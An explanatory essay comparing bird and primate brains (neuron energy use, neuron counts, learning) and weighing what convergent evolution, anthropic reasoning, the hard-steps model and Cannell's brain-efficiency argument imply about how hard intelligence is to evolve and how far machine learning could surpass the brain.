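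von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, measured the cost in pigeons. According to Scientific American, they gave ten birds a radioactive tracer that resembles glucose, followed it with a brain scanner and took blood samples to calculate how fast the brain was using glucose. In awake pigeons, 100 grams of brain used 27.29 micromoles of glucose a minute. The researchers then divided by the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 counts, about 147 million, and got 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron per minute. That is about a third of the mammalian average.

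Pigeons use less energy per neuron than humans mostly because they pack more neurons into each gram of brain. A human brain uses roughly 31 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams a minute, only slightly more than a pigeon's, but has less than half as many neurons per gram. Packing can't explain the whole difference between pigeons and rats. A rat's brain is about the same size as a pigeon's and its neurons are not much sparser, but it uses roughly 68 micromoles per 100 grams a minute, two and a half times as much. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), Güntürkün says that the small size of bird neurons cannot account for the difference alone and that the other causes are unknown.

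Von Eugen and colleagues suggest that bird neurons may process information more efficiently. But a neuron that fires less often or has fewer synapses would also use less glucose, and researchers cannot tell from a brain scan whether the neuron is efficient or just doing less work.

The tracer may also behave differently in birds. *Rapid 18F-FDG Uptake in Brain of Awake, Behaving Rat and Anesthetized Chicken* reports that the tracer washed out very quickly in starlings and crows, and that tracer levels fell in awake chickens but not in anaesthetised ones. If tracer escapes unnoticed, the brain appears to use less glucose than it really does. The blood samples help correct for this, but the result needs repeating in other birds, preferably with a second method.

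### A raven's brain and a chimpanzee's

A chimpanzee's cortex uses an estimated 18 times as much energy as a raven's pallium, because it has about 6 times as many neurons (7.4 billion versus 1.2 billion) and each uses about three times as much energy. Glucose releases about 2.8 joules per micromole, so the raven's pallium would use about 0.1 watts and the chimpanzee's cortex about 1.9. At the same mammalian rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would use about 22 watts, close to the usual estimate of 20.

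The answer changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chimpanzee's energy use as a multiple of the raven's |
|---|---|
| Pigeon neurons stand in for raven neurons | 18 |
| Raven neurons cost as much as mammalian ones | 6 |
| Only association neurons matter | 3 |
| Whole brains, with equal cost per gram | 25 |

Nobody has measured how much energy a raven's neurons use. Crows' neurons are more densely packed than pigeons', so each could use even less energy, but it could also use more if it is more active or has more connections. If each uses as much energy as a mammal's, the only remaining difference is the sixfold one in number of neurons.

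The third row concerns which neurons do the thinking. Ströckens and colleagues report that about 8% of cortical neurons in primates are in the prefrontal region. For a chimpanzee that is about 0.6 billion, roughly the same as the 0.5 to 0.7 billion in a crow's association areas. If these are the neurons that matter, the crow saves energy only because each of its neurons uses less. Güntürkün and colleagues say the comparison isn't entirely fair, because mammals also have association areas outside the prefrontal cortex. The true ratio is therefore probably higher than three.

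The last row is the chimpanzee's brain volume divided by the raven's, on the assumption that both kinds of tissue use about the same amount of energy per gram, as human and pigeon brains nearly do. The comparison includes the parts of the brain that control the body, and a chimpanzee has a much larger body to control.

The threefold energy saving is also an average over the whole brain. Mammalian cortical neurons use about ten times as much energy as cerebellar neurons. If a fifth of a mammal's neurons are cortical, each uses about 3.6 times the brain-wide average, which would make 1.9 watts too low for a chimpanzee's cortex. Birds' pallial neurons may also use more than their brain-wide average, but how much more is unknown, so the saving per pallial neuron could be larger or smaller than threefold.

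The calculation also leaves out synapses, which account for much of a brain's energy use. If each chimpanzee neuron had three times as many synapses as a raven neuron, the chimpanzee brain would still use 18 times as much energy, but it would also have 18 times as many synapses, so both brains would use the same energy per synapse. Brains store much of what they learn in synapses, so a raven managing with so few would be more surprising than one whose neurons each use little energy. Without synapse counts for ravens, nobody can say how much of their lower energy use comes from having fewer synapses.

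The most doubtful assumption is that ravens and chimpanzees are equally able, since the raven scores that Pika and colleagues reported are also consistent with chimpanzees being considerably better at some tasks. If chimpanzees are more capable, some of their extra energy supports that extra ability, but researchers have no scale for measuring how much. The evidence supports the claim that ravens use several times less energy on the tests that both animals pass, but not a precise figure of 18 times.

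### Architecture or scale?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, matched birds and primates by number of neurons rather than by ability. For its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), the group compared two pairs and asked people which animal in each behaved more intelligently.

| | Primate | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
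| About 3 billion neurons | Squirrel monkey (3.2 billion) | Blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion) |
| About 1.5 billion neurons | Owl monkey (1.5 billion) | Grey parrot (1.6 billion) |

Tegan McCaslin collected published observations of these animals and their closest relatives in the wild and summarised them by type of behaviour. She left out anything that involved training by people and, where possible, details that would reveal whether the animal was a bird or a primate. A panel of six, including McCaslin, rated a long version on a ten-point scale. She then gave a shorter version to 104 online workers and kept the answers of the 77 who understood the instructions. They rated tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social behaviour, and care of the young, and judged how much each type revealed about intelligence.

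The online raters considered tool use the most informative measure, and on it they rated the squirrel monkey and the macaw almost equally, both more than 3.5 points above the smaller-brained animals. They rated the monkeys somewhat higher on navigation and shelter and the parrots somewhat higher on social behaviour, and saw no clear differences in care of the young. Overall, their ratings distinguished larger-brained animals from smaller-brained ones much better than birds from primates.

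In *Primates vs birds* (2019), McCaslin concluded that the data do not support the idea that one architecture is greatly superior, but weakly support the idea that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities. She cautioned that she had not validated her method, and that the result does not conclusively show that many designs can work or that ability per neuron is equal. She sees a trend in which evolution has gained more by adding neurons than by refining designs.

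Her caution is justified because, with only two species of each kind, any other difference between the species could have produced the result. The gap in tool use depends on the lack of published reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, but researchers have studied both less than squirrel monkeys. Owl monkeys are active at night, when they are hard to observe, and grey parrots do use tools in captivity.

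Matching species by whole-brain neuron count also favours the birds if pallial neurons matter most. About 62% of a parrot's neurons are pallial, which gives the macaw about 1.9 billion, compared with about 1.3 billion in the squirrel monkey's cortex. If the two are equally intelligent, the monkey gets more out of each pallial neuron, the opposite of what comparing the raven with the chimpanzee suggests. Neither comparison is precise enough to show whether birds or primates get more from a neuron.

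In Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander read more into the survey, taking it to suggest that bird brains do just as well as primate brains, neuron for neuron, and that the difference between a pallium and a cortex doesn't matter much. He also gave a counterexample to simple neuron counting. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as humans. One explanation, which he quotes from a review by Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, is that whale neurons are far apart and send signals slowly. *Bird brains* suggests that the tightly packed neurons of crows and parrots may communicate faster, so the number of neurons is not a complete measure of what a brain can do.

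*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds need more neurons than mammals for the same computation because they lack pyramidal neurons, the mammalian cells that send long fibres to distant brain areas. But AI Impacts cites evidence that such cells are common in the bird pallium. If birds did need more neurons, it would also be hard to explain how ravens come close to apes in cognition with far fewer.

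### Cheaper cells or better learning?

A brain could save energy with smaller cells and shorter wires, a more economical arrangement of neurons, or a learning algorithm that gets more out of the same circuit. The first resembles better computer hardware. University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* compares it to a chip that fits more transistors into less silicon. A denser chip can run the same program on less power, but it doesn't improve the program.

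The low energy use of pigeon neurons seems to be mostly a saving of this kind. Pigeons learn many tasks more slowly than crows do, so low energy use per neuron evidently doesn't make an animal a good learner. The sixfold difference in neuron number between ravens and chimpanzees is harder to classify. Ravens could have a better architecture or learning algorithm, or many of the chimpanzee's extra neurons could do work that the tests did not measure.

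A better learning algorithm should let an animal learn more from the same experience, however much energy it uses. Magpies did better than rhesus monkeys with the same training in Wright's picture-matching experiments. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) reports that magpies have about six times as many pallial neurons as pigeons, or roughly 0.4 billion, while a rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons. The magpies therefore didn't succeed by having more neurons. They might have a better learning algorithm, but they might also pay attention to pictures in a way that suits the task.

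Differences among birds suggest that the number of neurons matters too. Magpies and pigeons have much the same brain plan and probably change their synapses in similar ways, yet magpies needed fewer examples to learn the general rule. The simplest explanation is that magpies have more neurons. To separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain plan, researchers could count how many trials species with similar numbers of pallial neurons but different brain plans need to learn the same task. Any advantage in the learning algorithm, unlike cells that use less energy, would matter directly for how far machines could improve on brains.

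### Why haven't birds grown bigger brains?

If bird neurons are small and use little energy, a bird with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's might be extremely intelligent, but no such bird is known. The largest bird brain that Güntürkün and colleagues mention weighed 123 grams, about a third as much as a chimpanzee's. It belonged to the dromornithids, 600-kilogram flightless birds that lived about 50,000 years ago. With neurons as dense as those in a rook's forebrain, it would have held about 25 billion, nearly as many as a chimpanzee's whole brain. With an ostrich's density, it would have held only about 3.4 billion. Nobody can count neurons in a fossil, but the ostrich shows that a large bird brain can have surprisingly few.

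AI Impacts lists several possible reasons why birds have not evolved larger brains. Flying animals have to stay light, and there may have been no available niche in which a larger brain would have been a net benefit. Chance may also have played a part, or the architecture of bird brains may stop working well above a certain size.

Flight explains why crows and parrots stayed small, but not why ostriches, which no longer fly, have so few neurons for their brain size. Small neurons may have evolved to save weight in the air, and flightless birds may have needed them less. Or the ostrich's lineage, which split off early, may never have had neurons packed as densely as a crow's.

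The time a bird takes to grow up may also limit how many neurons it has. Lefebvre points out that the larger crows and parrots spend longer in the nest, which gives their brains more time to add pallial neurons. A bird with many more neurons would probably need longer parental care, which would be worthwhile only if the bird lived long enough to use what it learned.

Ströckens and colleagues note that in songbirds and parrots, as in primates, the pallium grows almost in proportion to its number of neurons. In most other groups, neuron density falls as the pallium grows. If the pattern in songbirds and parrots held at any size, a pallium as dense as a crow's could hold 15 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex, in only about 75 to 110 grams. If each neuron used as much energy as a pigeon's, that pallium would run on about 1.3 watts.

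That extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence, because the largest living parrots have brains of only about 25 grams. Signals travel further in a bigger brain, so keeping them fast requires thicker fibres, which use more space and energy. A mammal's cortex can spread out and fold while its long fibres run underneath. In a bird's pallium, more of the fibres have to pass between clusters of cells, which might force the neurons apart as the brain grows. Nobody has calculated the brain size at which this would outweigh the advantage of having small neurons.

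## What does convergence say about how hard intelligence is to evolve?

Several lineages separately evolved abilities like those of a crow or an octopus from simple nervous systems, so this step was probably fairly easy. Convergence is much weaker evidence about how hard the earlier steps were, from the origin of life to the first neurons, or how hard it was to reach human-level intelligence later. It also doesn't show how much better a brain could be, since a level of ability that is easy to reach can be far from the best possible.

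### Moravec's argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, used animal intelligence to argue that engineers could soon build machines to match it. He noted that intelligence had evolved separately in molluscs and in several branches of the vertebrates. Some of his evidence was anecdotal, such as a film of an octopus pulling the cork out of a fishbowl to get at a lobster. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. He thought computers mainly lacked computing power. He estimated that they were about a million times too slow and that engineers could close the gap in a decade, which proved far too optimistic.

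In a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec spelled out the inference that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. But he did not think evolved brains were close to optimal. Evolution builds in stages, putting cells together into organs and organs into animals, which is much faster than searching every possible combination but wastes parts. He presumed that physics allows equivalents of human beings that are "vastly smaller and more efficient".

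In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), the computer scientist John McCarthy doubted that the existing ideas in artificial intelligence would be enough even with a billion times more computing power. He also objected to treating animals as a guide to design, because engineers can build things that evolution cannot.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

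Moravec's argument depends on intelligence being reasonably easy to evolve. The fact that humans evolved is not enough to show this, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it developed. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

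If intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, engineers who tried to evolve it on a computer might have to simulate a vast number of planets before it appeared on one.

Traits that humans did not need in order to exist give better evidence of how hard a trait is to evolve. In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because people could not exist on a planet where it had never evolved.

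### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and are asked how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, such as everyone God created. Your chance of being in the first ten rooms is 100% after heads and 1% after tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101, or about 99%.

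Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by 100 to one, so the odds end up even.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the first rule to echolocation. If you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us, then finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis, because a randomly chosen planet with such observers would be 100 times as likely to have it. SIA gives the same ratio here, since there are also 100 times as many observers who would see echolocation if it is common. The two rules give different results only for intelligence itself.

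| What people observe on Earth | Hypotheses compared | Ratio under SSA | Ratio under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echolocation | On all inhabited planets, or on 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Human-level intelligence | On most planets with life, or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 | About 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Like the earlier example with twenty features, the echolocation result holds only if someone chose the trait before checking whether it had evolved on Earth.

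Someone who accepts SIA hardly needs the evidence from animals. Even if other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, SIA would still leave easy intelligence more probable by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶. But SIA does not favour the easiest possible intelligence, because if intelligence evolved quickly and everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no visible neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom also note that under SIA, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one, which many people find hard to accept. For readers who reject SIA for this reason, the case for easy intelligence depends on evidence such as convergence.

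### What crows and octopuses add

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the selection effect guarantees only that we will find one intelligent lineage, our own. Mammals, birds and cephalopods probably evolved their higher brain circuits separately, but mammals include our lineage, so only birds and cephalopods are extra evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten lineages besides our own started from a worm-like ancestor, and that each had a 20% chance of evolving crow-like or octopus-like intelligence if such intelligence is easy to evolve and a 0.1% chance if it is hard. Two successes and eight failures would then be about 6,800 times as probable if it is easy as if it is hard. Counting our own lineage as a third success would wrongly multiply that ratio by another 200.

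Even the correct ratio applies only to evolution after that ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the ancestor already had neurons, which they treat as having evolved only once, and perhaps some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Such a feature could go unnoticed, as the opsins and *Pax-6* genes inherited by separately evolved eyes show. Even if the ancestor acquired these traits by luck, its descendants would have had the same 20% chance, so the crows and octopuses are not evidence against that luck.

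The lineages might also have shared a lucky environment. Clever birds, primates, whales and elephants all evolved their large brains after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If large brains on land required such a disaster, crows and elephants show only that intelligence evolves easily after one. This objection applies less to octopuses, which live in a different environment, though the extinction affected the sea too.

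A clever animal's brain also might not be a design that could be built up to human level. Shulman and Bostrom draw a comparison with chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that do not carry over to other tasks. The comparison probably underrates crows, which apply rules to new problems, something a chess program cannot do. It is harder to dismiss for octopuses, because researchers have tested them on far fewer kinds of problem.

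### Why is there no second human-level species?

No crow, octopus or elephant has reached human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the last steps towards it are hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to get there may stop others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of the dominant tool user, so a second species would have had to reach that level at almost the same time. Even if one were certain to do so at some random moment in the 50 million years after humans, the chance of its happening within the first 100,000 years would be only one in 500.

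Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, argues instead that the biological obstacles are not high enough to explain why human intelligence is unique. Whales returned to the sea and several groups evolved flight, and both required changes to bone, muscle and metabolism at least as profound as those behind human intelligence. He describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, which grew larger mainly by continuing its rapid fetal growth into infancy. He proposes that human-like intelligence usually harms the animals that have it, partly because of the emotional and social complexity that comes with it, so natural selection seldom keeps it. This is speculative, but a trait can be rare because it is hard to build or because it seldom benefits the animal. People often confuse these two reasons, and only the first would be a problem for engineers.

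Neither explanation accounts for why the first human-level species took so long to appear.

### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used that delay to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's roughly 10-billion-year life. Carter thought that the time evolution normally needs to produce observers was unrelated to how long stars last, so there was no reason for the two to be similar. If evolution normally needed much less time, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it normally needs far longer than stars last, and that observers exist only on the rare planets where it happened to be quick. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to defend the assumption that unrelated times seldom match. Of about 3,000 half-lives, only 38 fall within a factor of ten of one year. That supports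 the assumption for processes that really are unrelated, but Carter's critics dispute that life and its planet are unrelated.

Carter suggested that humans depended on one or two "hard steps", meaning essential events that would normally take longer than the time available. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. If a step takes *m* years on average and *m* is much longer than the available time *t*, its chance of happening in time is about *t*/*m*. For *n* such steps in a row, the chance is proportional to *t*ⁿ divided by all the values of *m* multiplied together. Among planets that complete every step before their habitable time *T* runs out, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore

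(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

The values of *m* cancel out, so we can't tell from the timing on a successful planet how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. If you hear only about the successes, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours seems to take about as long as one that normally takes ten. For the same reason, *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) warns against treating life's early appearance on Earth as proof that life starts easily.

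The timing limits the number of hard steps. Hanson assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years, out of a total of about 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth did. With twenty, only about 1% would have. The average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1), where *T* is the total habitable time and *n* is the number of hard steps. This matches Earth's 1.1 billion years if there were four steps.

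On this model, few hard steps are likely to have occurred recently. If humanity's arrival completed the last of seven hard steps, the chance that another occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. The chance that another occurred in the 560 million years since the ancestor we share with octopuses is about 56%, or 34% if there were four steps. Timing alone therefore cannot rule out a hard step between worms and apes, and crows and octopuses are better evidence on that question.

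Neither kind of evidence would reveal an early dead end. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear fills every niche and usually cannot be scaled up. Most planets would then get stuck at a local optimum, and the lucky ones would have the same history as Earth. Engineers can abandon a failed design and start again more easily than evolution can.

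### The 2025 reassessment

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (published in *Science Advances* in early 2025) that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for calling it improbable.

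Mills and colleagues offer other reasons why an event might look unique. Other lineages may have made the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The amoeba *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestor of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know the step had happened twice. The first lineage to succeed may also block later ones by taking the available niches or changing the planet. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have blocked other hominins this way, though researchers dispute whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

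Mills and colleagues attribute humans' late appearance to the environment. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years. Humans therefore could not have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but they predict that, if they are right, detectable technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

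In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson accepts that each step might have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that this theory doesn't explain why the gaps between the big steps are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left, or why the universe looks empty. He says that explaining the emptiness without hard steps requires another kind of very improbable event, in which a planet has a single chance to fall into the right state.

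Hanson's point about the gaps is weaker than it looks. Mills and colleagues put the shortest gaps at 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion. If five steps fell at random times, as the hard-steps model implies, the longest of the four gaps between them would be at most three times the shortest only about one time in ten. The history is therefore more regular than the model predicts, although Mills and colleagues do not derive the spacing from their own model either. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is a better objection, but the barrier could lie at the origin of life or in the future of technological species, so it may have nothing to do with brains.

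The oxygen argument also leaves room for one hard step near the end, which could be the step from ape-like to human-level intelligence. If the human window opened 400 million years ago and will last another billion, humans appeared 29% of the way through it. A single hard step would be completed that early 29% of the time, but two would be completed that early only 8% of the time. Engineers do not have to invent cells, so steps that came before nervous systems matter much less for artificial intelligence.

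### Easy to reach or close to the ceiling?

How often lineages reach a given level of ability depends on how many paths lead there. On a fitness landscape, ten lineages might all climb to 1,000 metres whether the highest summit is at 1,010 metres or 8,000. Their repeated success shows that 1,000 metres is easy to reach, but not how high the summit is.

Intelligence could be easy to evolve either because small improvements lead from many starting points to a few good designs or because many designs are adequate. Separate lineages would keep evolving it in either case, so the number of times it evolved can't show which explanation is right.

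If intelligence were hard to evolve, that would be no better guide to how good brains can get. Even if human brains took enormous luck to evolve, they could still be mediocre, since chance would have produced the first design that worked well enough. Shulman and Bostrom give some reasons to expect that evolution left room for improvement. Natural selection favours survival rather than intelligence, and a larger brain uses more energy and slows growth. Much of selection also acts on unrelated traits, such as resistance to parasites. These reasons would hold even if intelligence had evolved only once.

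Humans are more intelligent than crows, octopuses and other apes, so those animals did not reach the highest possible level. But if the human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain, as Arold argues, humans may have passed them mainly by having more neurons. We would then still not know whether any brain, including ours, learns as well as its number of neurons allows.

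## What does convergence say about how far learning algorithms can improve on the brain?

Convergence is some reason to think that a few circuit layouts work best under the conditions animals face, but it is much weaker evidence about how well brains learn. This is because birds, mammals and octopuses probably all inherited synapses that could change with experience from a common ancestor, and all face limits that machines do not. Estimates of how far a learning algorithm could surpass the brain range from very little to about a trillionfold, partly because researchers measure different things.

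### Three kinds of headroom

A learning system can improve on the brain by matching its performance with less energy or computation, by matching it after less experience, or by performing better with the same resources and experience. Suppose a professional Go player has spent ten years and 40,000 games learning with a brain that uses 20 watts. A machine that reached the same level in ten years on 2 watts would improve on the brain's energy use. One that needed only 4,000 games would improve on its use of experience, and one that beat the professional after the same number of games on the same power would improve on its performance. A machine that wins after four million games on many kilowatts has not shown any of these improvements, however well it plays.

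Energy is also different from computation, which is the number of arithmetic steps. Researchers usually count these in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication). A better learning algorithm needs fewer steps, while a better chip only uses less energy for each one.

The animal evidence is mainly about energy. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian neurons, but the saving seems to come from the cells rather than from how the birds learn. The best evidence about how much experience learning requires is that Anthony Wright's magpies applied a rule to new pictures after training that was too short for rhesus monkeys. Nobody has run a comparable test on octopuses. We can learn almost nothing from animals about the best performance possible with given resources, because researchers can't give a crow ten times as many neurons or a thousand years of practice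 and see where it stops improving.

### The case for little headroom

The machine-learning engineer Jacob Cannell thinks the brain leaves little room for improvement, partly because of convergence. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he attributes intelligence to one simple learning procedure, roughly Bayesian inference, that evolved several times. He thinks researchers in deep learning (the training of artificial networks with many layers) had worked out much of it by the 1990s. On this view, a system's intelligence depends mainly on how much computation goes into training it. He thinks humans differ from other primates mostly because a larger brain and a longer childhood gave them about ten times as much training.

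The resemblance between bird and mammal brains is only limited evidence that the brain's way of learning is hard to improve on. Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* that both groups built on inherited circuits. If every lineage also inherited the same learning rule, that rule could be excellent or simply the only one available.

Cannell's main argument comes from physics. *Brain Efficiency* (2022) compares the brain with the least energy that any computer could use for the same work. The starting point is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that a device must release when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny unit of energy. A device that worked at this minimum would make an error half the time, so Cannell assumes that a practical one needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt per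 bit. He then estimates what the synapses require:

1. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each of which passes on a signal about once every two seconds. Together they perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and he allows for up to 10¹⁵.
2. Each operation resembles a multiplication accurate to about eight binary digits. A synapse represents numbers by amounts of electric charge, which are noisy, so it has to move about 100,000 charged particles to be that accurate. This takes about 6,000 electronvolts.
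3. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to about 0.1 watts. At 10¹⁵ it comes to about 1 watt.

He estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times his minimum.

Cannell also explains the brain's slowness by its limited power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than the clock of a computer chip. The same circuits running a million times faster would use about 10 megawatts. Running slowly lets a brain use its small power supply for an enormous memory instead. Cannell estimates that human synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly what the senses take in over a lifetime. He also notes that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved brains with billions of cortical neurons and lifespans of more than 40 years, as one would expect if the size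 of a brain's memory has to match the amount of experience it takes in.

Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, the same small space to cool, and about 10 billion moments of experience. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* summarises him as claiming that computers are approaching the same Pareto frontier from a different region of design space.

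### Objections to the physics

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a blog post by DaemonicSigil, disputed the energy minimum. Representing a reliable bit may take 1 electronvolt, but a computer could in principle recover all but 0.02 electronvolts of it. Physics doesn't require a computer to multiply with noisy charges either. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

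Cannell replied that only reversible computers could recover the energy, and that hardly anyone is trying to build one. He agreed that he should always say "limits for conventional computation". This concession matters a lot for what is possible in principle, but little for predicting the machines of the next decade.

His estimate for wiring fared worse. *Brain Efficiency* gives a lower bound of about 10 femtojoules (10 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) to send one bit one millimetre. A commenter checked this against a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. With an input of 1 watt, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times below the bound. The bound is therefore not a law of nature, though the cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre, so the comparison does not show that thin wires could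 do as well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) records that the contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, also start from the Landauer limit, but they count only the bits that a calculation has to erase, about ten for each low-precision FLOP, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. On Cannell's figures the brain achieves between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, which is 300,000 to 3 million times less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom Cannell was answering, had put the factor at about half a million.

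Either way, these are limits on hardware, and a brain could be close to them while running a poor learning algorithm. One critic wrote that Cannell's arguments about software were far weaker than those about hardware. Cannell called them "softer and less quantitative", and based them mainly on his early prediction that larger networks would keep improving.

Energy may also be the wrong measure for machines. Another commenter compared the brain with a bird, which may use fewer calories per mile than a jet but cannot carry passengers across an ocean. A human brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses that much in about three minutes. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than modern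 AI systems. But a company that can pay for the electricity may not need its machines to match the brain's efficiency.

### Limits that animals share and machines do not

All the intelligent lineages could have the same ceiling because they share constraints that machines may not face. The table lists the main constraints and how someone who expects little room for improvement on the brain could reply.

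| Limit on every brain | Does a machine face it? | Reply from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire slowly | No, chips switch about a million times faster | At fixed power, a faster machine has less memory within reach |
| The animal has to eat enough to feed its brain | No, the limit is the cost of power and chips | Cost still matters when millions of copies run |
| Synapses learn from signals close to them | No, a computer can use information from the whole network | Brains may have found a good approximation |
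| Evolution proceeds by small steps | Less, because engineers can start again | Engineers who start again often reach brain-like solutions |
| Each brain learns from one life | No, machines can pool the experience of many copies | More experience is not a better algorithm |

Local learning matters most for algorithms. Suppose a signal *x* passes through two connections in a row, with strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂, so that the output is *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If the correct output is *t*, learning should reduce the error ½(*y* − *t*)². The slope of the error shows how to change each connection:

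- for *w*₁, the slope is (*y* − *t*)*w*₂*x*
- for *w*₂, the slope is (*y* − *t*)*w*₁*x*

With *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 2 and *t* = 2, the output is 1 and the slopes are −2 and −0.5. Both connections should get stronger, *w*₁ by four times as much as *w*₂. But if *w*₂ were −2, *w*₁ would have to get weaker. The right change at the first synapse therefore depends on the strength of a later synapse in a different cell. Computers solve this with backpropagation, which works backward from the error through every layer to find the slope for every connection at once. Nobody knows how a synapse in a brain would get information about the strength of later synapses.

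Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, argue that brains must have some efficient way to work out how to adjust their synapses. The simplest alternative is to adjust one synapse at a time and keep each change that improves performance. At ten synapses a second, a brain with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 600,000 years to try each one once. Rules that strengthen synapses between neurons that are active together are faster, but Marblestone and colleagues think these are also too weak to explain what brains can learn. They describe several circuits that could carry error signals backward or approximate the result.

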